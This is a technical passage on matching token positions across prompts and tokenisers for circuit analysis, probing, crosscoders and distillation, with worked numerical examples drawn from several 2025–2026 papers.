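Finally, longer spans add more terms to the sum. If every token edge between two spans scores 0.1, the span edge scores 0.1 when both spans have one token, but 0.9 when both have three, because there are then nine token edges. A tokeniser that splits more words can therefore raise an edge's rank even if no single connection is stronger. The tested circuit also gets bigger, because each span edge includes all its token edges.

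Dividing by the number of token edges would correct for length but give a low score to a long span in which only one token matters. If one edge out of nine scores 0.9 and the rest score zero, the sum is 0.9 and the average is 0.1, the same as when all nine edges score 0.1. Reporting the largest single score alongside the sum and the average would distinguish the two cases.

Signed scores can still cancel within a span. If a name's first token contributes +0.4 and its last token −0.4, the span scores zero. Schemas reduce cancellation between different parts of a prompt, but opposite effects would be hardest to notice among the subwords of one name.

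### Other ways to match positions

Later work has not settled on one solution. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* leaves position-aware discovery to future research, and studies published in 2026 use different methods.

One method estimates the match from fixed markers. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) uses prompts with headings such as SITUATION and CONSTRAINT, in which different dates or amounts need different numbers of tokens. It first matches the headings, then spreads the positions between them in proportion:

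p′ = a′ + (p − a) × (b′ − a′) / (b − a)

Here a and b are the positions of neighbouring markers in the first prompt, and a′ and b′ are the positions of the same markers in the second. If the markers are at 20 and 24 in one prompt and at 20 and 28 in the other, position 22 maps to 24. This keeps each patch in the right section, but the words at the matched positions may be unrelated. For the residual stream, the study patched only the last token before the model's choice, which can be located without interpolation.

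Another option is to give up on position. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) studies the features active when a model recalls a fact, and asks about the same fact in several phrasings. It adds each feature's scores over all positions in a prompt, divides by the prompt's median, and discards features whose effects change direction between phrasings. It then combines the m prompts with a power mean:

score = ((1/m) Σ_p Φ(p)^ρ)^(1/ρ)

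Φ(p) is the feature's score in prompt p. A ρ of ½ favours features that recur across phrasings, and a ρ of 2 favours features with a strong effect in at least one prompt. For example, a feature that scores 3 and 0 in two prompts gets 0.75 with ρ = ½ and 2.12 with ρ = 2, whereas a feature that scores 1 in both gets 1 either way. The method avoids matching tokens between prompts, but the combined score doesn't show where in a prompt a feature acts.

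*HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a second network to choose which token positions to patch. The network receives a description such as "the country of a city", along with the model's activations on two prompts of any length. It pairs tokens across the prompts and selects the part of the activation to copy. For "Vienna is in" and "I love Paris", it pairs "nna", the last piece of "Vienna", with "Paris". After the patch, the model completes the first prompt with "France".

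HyperDAS scored 84.7 with Llama3-8B on RAVEL, a set of prompts about the attributes of cities, people and other entities. A similar method that always used the last token of the entity scored 76.0. The score averages how often a patch changes the intended attribute and how often it leaves the others alone.

This gain doesn't prove that the model stores the attribute at the chosen tokens. For city names of three tokens, the network usually read from the last token in one prompt but wrote to the second-to-last in the other. In late layers, it sometimes wrote to punctuation in structured text. Sun and colleagues warn that a powerful search can find places that can be used to steer the output but that the model doesn't normally use.

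They also trained a version that treats the two prompts symmetrically. It favoured the last token in both. Its overall score was only 76.9, mainly because it did badly on verbs. On cities, though, it averaged 83.9, slightly above the unrestricted version's 82.4 and well above the fixed-token method's 66.9. For cities, then, most of the improvement didn't require different tokens for reading and writing.

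## Matching tokens to words and between tokenisers

Some analyses need to match a model's tokens to the words of a text, or to another model's tokens for the same text. Character offsets help with both. They record where each token starts and ends in the original text, which is the same for every tokeniser.

### Character offsets

A span [a, b) starts at character a and ends just before character b, counting from zero. GPT-2's tokens for "The model is autoregressive" have these spans:

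| Token | Span |
|---|---|
| "The" | [0, 3) |
| " model" | [3, 9) |
| " is" | [9, 12) |
| " aut" | [12, 16) |
| "oregressive" | [16, 27) |

The word "autoregressive" covers characters [13, 27). A token belongs to a word if their spans overlap, so this word has the tokens " aut" and "oregressive". The space at character 12 is part of " aut" but not of the word. Some tokeniser software leaves such spaces out of the spans it reports, so checking for overlap is safer than checking that the spans start at the same character.

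One token can overlap two units. For example, a researcher might count each punctuation mark as a unit when the vocabulary has a single token for a full stop followed by a quotation mark. No rule can recover a separate value for each mark from that token, so it is better to treat the two marks as one unit. Special tokens don't correspond to any characters in the text and should be excluded from word values.

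A single character can also take several tokens. Byte-level tokenisers can split an emoji or a Khmer letter into parts that character offsets can't separate. Byte offsets solve this because each byte belongs to exactly one token. Offsets must also refer to the text before the tokeniser alters it. For example, XGLM's tokeniser converts styled letters to ordinary ones before splitting a word, which can change the number of bytes in it.

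### From token values to word values

Once the tokens of each word are known, the right way to combine their values depends on the quantity.

| Quantity | Value for a word of several tokens |
|---|---|
| Log-probability or surprisal | Sum |
| Attention to the word | Sum |
| Attention from the word | Average |
| Activation for a probe | Last token, or the average |
| Attribution score | Sum if the scores are additive, otherwise one score for the whole word |

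By the chain rule, a word's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, with the correction for word endings where it applies. Averaging them instead makes split words look too predictable, because the later tokens are often easy to guess. In the invented figures for "autoregressive", the sum is −9.72 and the average is −4.86.

For attention, the rule follows from the fact that each position's weights add up to one. If a later token puts 0.10 of its attention on " aut" and 0.25 on "oregressive", then 0.35 of its attention goes to the word. But " aut" and "oregressive" each have a full set of weights of their own, so adding those would give the word a total of 2. With a_ij for the weight that position i puts on position j, the attention from word W to word V is

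A(W, V) = (1 / |W|) Σ_i Σ_j a_ij

where i runs over the tokens of W, j runs over the tokens of V, and |W| is the number of tokens in W. The values from each word still add up to one.

Summing the attention to a word's tokens favours words with more tokens. A head that spreads its attention evenly gives a three-token word three times as much as a one-token word. Researchers can check for this by comparing a word's total with its share of the token positions. In a causal model, averaging the attention from a word's tokens mixes weights computed before the whole word is available with weights computed after. The last token's weights alone better show where the model attends once it has the whole word.

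Attribution scores estimate how much each input token contributed to an output. For example, a word split into three tokens might have scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, while an unsplit word has a score of 0.5.

| Rule | Split word | Unsplit word | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.6 | 0.5 | Split word |
| Average | 0.2 | 0.5 | Unsplit word |
| Largest score | 0.3 | 0.5 | Unsplit word |

Whether token scores are summed or averaged can change which word looks more important. Some attribution methods produce scores that add up to the total change in the output. For these methods, the sum is the natural choice because it estimates the whole word's contribution. If a word is split into three tokens with an average score of 0.2, the average would rise to 0.6 if the tokeniser kept the word whole and its total contribution stayed the same.

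Other methods give every token a positive score, such as the length of a gradient, so each extra piece of a word raises the word's total. Researchers can avoid combining scores by replacing the whole word and measuring the change in the output once. If that is too slow, they can report both the sum and the average to show which conclusions depend on how the scores are combined.

### Which activation to give a probe

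A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property, such as a verb's tense, from activations. It needs one vector per word. Ács, Kádár and Kornai compared ways to get that vector from a word's pieces in *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference* (2021), using two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa, in nine languages. For probes of grammatical word forms, the common practice of using the first piece's vector gave the worst results, and a learned weighted average gave the best. For part-of-speech tagging, a small recurrent network applied to all the pieces did best.

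Those models use attention in both directions, so even the first piece can receive information about the rest of the word. In a causal model it can't, which makes the first piece an even worse choice. Newer experiments on split words support using the last piece. Kaplan and colleagues' classifier identified real words far more reliably from the last piece than from the one before it. The layer matters too, since Busigin and Pinter found that words split into more pieces took more layers to combine.

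The average of a word's token vectors includes vectors computed before the model had processed the whole word. If "shown" is split into "show" and "n", half of the average comes from "show". The average's length also depends on the number of tokens. For example, three vectors of length 10 at right angles to each other have an average of length 10/√3, or about 5.8. Rare words are usually split into more tokens, so a probe could use this length to separate them from common words without detecting their meaning.

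The last piece has a different weakness. If it is "ed", a probe for past tense can succeed by recognising that token, whether or not the model has combined it with the rest of the verb. Training the same probe on the input embeddings shows how well it can do from the token's identity alone. Testing on words with equal numbers of pieces, and on endings absent from the probe's training data, removes more of these shortcuts. The last piece may be the wrong choice for questions about spelling, because it can lose information about the earlier tokens.

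### Windows that cover the same text

The useful positions for comparing two models are those where both tokenisers end a token. A window is the shortest stretch of text from one shared boundary to the next. If one tokeniser splits "unhappiness" into "un" and "happiness", its tokens end at characters 2 and 11. If the other splits it into "unhappi" and "ness", its tokens end at characters 7 and 11. Only the boundary at 11 is shared, so the whole word forms one window.

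Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, find these windows by comparing decoded text. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns one set of features for two models, and its training data consists of pairs of activations that belong together. One of their tokenisers has "1989" as a single token, and another splits it into "198" and "9". The algorithm works as follows:

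1. Skip any special tokens and tokens that contain only whitespace.
2. Compare the next token from each model. "1989" and "198" don't match.
3. Add a token to whichever window has the shorter text. The second window becomes "198" and "9".
4. Compare again. Both windows now spell "1989", so they match.
5. Keep the activation at the last token of each window, "1989" in one model and "9" in the other, and continue after them.

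Jiralerspong and Bricken do not use the activation at "198". They hope that attention has brought the meaning of the whole window into the last token.

In a test on 1,000 texts from a mixture of web pages and chats, the algorithm aligned 992 for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and 991 for GPT-OSS-20B and a Qwen3-8B model that DeepSeek had trained further. A text counted as aligned if the algorithm could follow it to the end, whether or not the paired activations represented the same thing.

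A window's start stays fixed as the window grows, so a character that the two tokenisers decode differently stays in every larger window, and the two texts can never match. The algorithm then keeps only the text before the failure. Seven of the eight failures for Llama and Qwen were in chats, and six involved special characters such as curly quotation marks, arrows and box-drawing symbols. Curly quotation marks also appeared in six of the nine failures for the other pair. The losses are small, but they fall mostly on particular kinds of text, so a study of emoji or program output should count its own failures.

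Jiralerspong and Bricken trained each crosscoder on 100 million pairs from the models' middle layers. They excluded vectors more than twice as long as the median, partly because Qwen's activations at the first position could be ten times the median. To test the result, they took a steering vector that made Llama flatter the user and translated it into Qwen's activations through the shared features. The translated vector made Qwen flatter the user in a very similar way. This is good evidence that the pairs match well overall, but weak evidence about windows in which only one model splits the word.

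They wanted to find features that exist in only one model. They report one in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and one in Llama for American exceptionalism, and steering with these features changed the models' answers as expected. Different tokenisation could also make a feature appear exclusive to one model. For example, a feature that responds to the token "9" after "198" has no counterpart in a model whose tokeniser keeps "1989" as one token. Researchers can check for this by seeing whether a feature's strongest activations fall mainly in text windows that have different numbers of tokens in the two models.

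Character offsets avoid the fixed-start problem. *CSD* (Yang, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2026) uses them for distillation, which trains a student model to match a teacher's probabilities. The method starts where a token begins in both models and extends whichever model's range ends earlier, until both ranges end at the same character. It then compares their decoded text, allowing for some differences in spaces and Unicode form, and discards any ranges that don't match. Since offsets refer to the original text, a mismatched character doesn't hide the next shared boundary, and matching can resume there.

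### One alignment for four models

Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, extended window matching to four models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. They trained one sparse autoencoder with a shared list of features and a separate encoder and decoder for each model. The algorithm keeps extending the window whose text is shortest until all four windows contain the same text, ignoring differences in capitalisation, spacing and Unicode form. It again uses only the last token's activation from each window. If a window reaches the limit of 16 tokens without a match, the algorithm drops the rest of that chunk of text and starts again on the next.

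On English educational web pages, 99.92% of about 11,500 chunks aligned completely. Alignment was mostly easy because 93.0% of the four million windows contained exactly one token from each model. The tokens discarded inside longer windows made up about 4–7% of each model's total.

Nine chunks failed. Seven contained Khmer, Hebrew or Lao text in which some tokens ended partway through a character. Software decodes such a fragment as a replacement symbol, which can't match anything until later tokens supply the remaining bytes, and a run of these fragments can exceed the 16-token limit. The other two chunks contained 17-digit numbers from article identifiers. Ognev and colleagues attribute those failures to Qwen3 and Gemma, which use one token per digit. That explains why the windows reached the limit so quickly, but it also puts a boundary after every digit, so the other two tokenisers must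 also have failed to share a boundary within the first 16 digits.

When features were selected separately for each model, the shared autoencoder explained nearly as much of the variance in the activations as autoencoders trained on one model each (80.3% on average, compared with 83.1%). Each model had 128 active features per token. On average, 59 of these were active in all four models, compared with about 3 expected by chance.

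This average is very weak evidence about split words, because it would still be about 59 if the models agreed on 63 features in the one-token windows and on none in the other 7%. Ognev and colleagues checked agreement separately by token frequency, type of content and position in the text, and it stayed between 52 and 60. Comparing windows by length would test the choice of the last token more directly.

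A fifth model can also be added later. Each matched position is stored with its character offset, so a new tokeniser can process the same text and map its tokens onto the existing windows. If the new model has no token boundary where a window ends, training skips that position for the new model only. The original four models' data and the descriptions of the shared features don't change.

### Comparing log-probabilities

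Researchers can also use windows to compare two models' log-probabilities one stretch of text at a time. Suppose one model gives "1989" a log-probability of −3.0, and another splits it into "198" and "9", with log-probabilities of −2.4 and −0.2. The second model's total is −2.6, so it predicted the year slightly better. Comparing −3.0 with the log-probability of either piece alone would overstate the gap.

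Some analyses need a value at every token of one particular model. Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, train a model with rewards based on how likely a second model, the verifier, finds its answers. The verifier has its own tokeniser, so they divide each of its log-probabilities according to overlapping characters. For token t of the trained model, the value is

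v_t = Σ_s w_ts log p_s

where log p_s is the log-probability of verifier token s, and w_ts is the share of that token's characters that fall inside t.

Their worked example is "unhappiness", split into "un" and "happiness" by the trained model. They print the verifier's tokens as "unhappy" and "ness", but those would misspell the word, and the spans they give correspond to "unhappi" and "ness". With invented log-probabilities of −7.0 and −0.4, the division is:

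| Verifier token | Share for "un" | Share for "happiness" |
|---|---|---|
| "unhappi" (−7.0) | −2.0 | −5.0 |
| "ness" (−0.4) | 0 | −0.4 |
| Total | −2.0 | −5.4 |

The token "un" has two of the seven characters in "unhappi", so it receives two sevenths of −7.0, which is −2.0. The two totals add up to −7.4, the verifier's log-probability for the whole word. Averaging the overlapping tokens instead would give −7.0 for "un" and −3.7 for "happiness", which add up to −10.7 because "unhappi" counts in full towards "un" and then again towards "happiness". Even where one of the trained model's tokens contains several whole verifier tokens, averaging would make the reward depend on how finely the verifier splits the text. In practice, Gorbett and Shirazi leave out tokens that contain only whitespace, so a small part of the total can still be lost.

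The sum is reliable, but the division within a token is arbitrary. The verifier gave "unhappi" a single probability, from which we can't tell how surprising each letter was. Suppose a text starting with "un" had a probability of 0.002 under the verifier, and "happi" was then fairly likely. Then "un" should receive about −6.2 of the −7.0 and "happi" only −0.8, whereas the overlap rule gives "happi" the larger share. The character-level methods described earlier can calculate the split properly, but they require more computation.

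Gorbett and Shirazi call their token-level reward a heuristic. For a single score per answer, they recommend calculating the score entirely with the verifier's own tokens, which requires no alignment. Overlap weights are adequate for adding up values over whole words or sentences, but unreliable for identifying which part of a word a model gave a low probability.

### Why matching by index fails

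The simplest alternative is to pair the first token of one model with the first token of the other, the second with the second, and so on. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, show what happens in a sentence containing "ammonium nitrate". The teacher's tokeniser has one token for "ammonium", and the student's has "ammon" and "ium". If both keep "nitrate" whole, the pairs are:

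| Teacher | Student, by index | Student, by text |
|---|---|---|
| " ammonium" | " ammon" | " ammon" + "ium" |
| " nitrate" | "ium" | " nitrate" |
| "." | " nitrate" | "." |
| – | "." (dropped) | – |

One extra token from the student's tokeniser shifts every later pair and leaves the student's last token unpaired. The pairs line up again only if the teacher's tokeniser produces an extra token later in the text.

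Shang and colleagues distilled the safety training of a small model, SafeLM-1.7B, into Llama-3.2-3B. They compared Universal Logit Distillation (ULD), which pairs tokens by index, with GOLD, which groups them by the text they cover. They then trained the students further on school mathematics, which often weakens safety training, and tested them with harmful requests. The ULD student complied with 23.58% of the requests on average and the GOLD student with 11.57%. A student with ordinary safety training and no teacher complied with 18.74%, so pairing by index did worse than using no teacher.

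The comparison changes more than the alignment, because ULD also ignores which token each probability belongs to. It sorts both models' probabilities from highest to lowest and compares those with the same rank, whereas GOLD does this only for tokens that have no counterpart in the other vocabulary. The distillation experiments by Yang and colleagues help separate the two effects, because they aligned tokens by text for every method. They paired each of two students, Llama and Gemma, with each of two teachers, Qwen and Phi. ULD still had the lowest average test score of the distillation methods in every pairing except Gemma with Phi, where it beat GOLD. Some of the difference that Shang and colleagues found may therefore come from how ULD compares vocabularies. The argument against pairing tokens by index doesn't depend on Shang and colleagues' result, because the paired tokens plainly refer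 to different text.

### What a match guarantees

At a shared boundary, both models have processed the same text, but their full inputs may still differ. The matching algorithms skip special tokens, and a chat template can insert ordinary words, such as a default system message, that the other model never receives. Researchers should either use plain text for both models or check that the templates add equivalent content.

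Positions inside a window have no such match. After "198", one model has processed the first three digits of "1989". The other model, which reads "1989" as a single token, has processed either none of it or all of it, so it has no corresponding activation. Interpolating between positions would produce a vector that neither model computed.

Even at a shared token boundary, one model may still be combining the pieces of a word that the other received as a single token. The middle layers are probably late enough to compare most words in models with RoPE. In Busigin and Pinter's tests, models with learned absolute positions combined the pieces much later, so a difference between models at an early or middle layer could come from this delay rather than from a difference in knowledge.

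Late layers have a different problem, because they prepare the next token. If the next word is "1989", one model's activation must favour the token "1989" and the other's must favour "198", even if both models predict the same text. This may be one reason Ognev and colleagues reconstructed one model's activations from another's features better in middle layers than in late ones, though other differences between the layers could also explain the gap. In an earlier version of their experiment, the features explained 65.2% of the variance in the middle layers and 60.2% in the late ones.

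The next-token distributions can't be compared entry by entry either. GPT-OSS-20B has 199,998 tokens and the DeepSeek model has 151,643, so at least 48,000 GPT-OSS tokens have no counterpart in the DeepSeek vocabulary. Yang and colleagues instead compare the probabilities of events that both models can express. When each model has one token in the window, these events are the tokens with the same text in both vocabularies. All remaining probability goes into one extra category, so each model's probabilities still sum to one.

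When one model has several tokens, they keep all but the last fixed and vary the last. Suppose the text contains "120", which is one token for the student and three for the teacher ("1", "2" and "0"). The events are the numbers 120 to 129. If the teacher gives the three digits probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, its probability for "120" is 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.06, which can be compared directly with the student's probability for the token "120". The same run also gives the teacher's probabilities for "121" to "129", because they share the first two digits. "135" falls into the extra category, because the teacher never processed "1" followed by "3".

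Including these alternatives, rather than only the sequence in the text, raised the Llama-3.2-1B student's average score on five tests from 33.58 to 33.84 with the Qwen teacher and from 35.22 to 35.84 with the Phi teacher. These gains are small, and a student can improve even if the events are not exactly equivalent.

Two tokens with the same spelling can stand for different events in different tokenisers. Suppose two models both assign probability 0.06 to the next word being "car" and 0.04 to it being "cars". The first model has tokens for both words, so it gives " car" a probability of 0.06. The second has no token for " cars" and splits it into " car" and "s", so it gives " car" a probability of 0.10. The log-probabilities of " car" differ by 0.51, although the models make identical predictions about the text.

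The word-probability correction removes this error, but adding up log-probabilities within windows doesn't, because " car" is a complete window in both models. After " car", the second model gives a probability of 0.6 to the start of a new word, so the corrected probability is 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.06. Researchers who compare individual words between models should therefore apply the correction to both models after matching the text.
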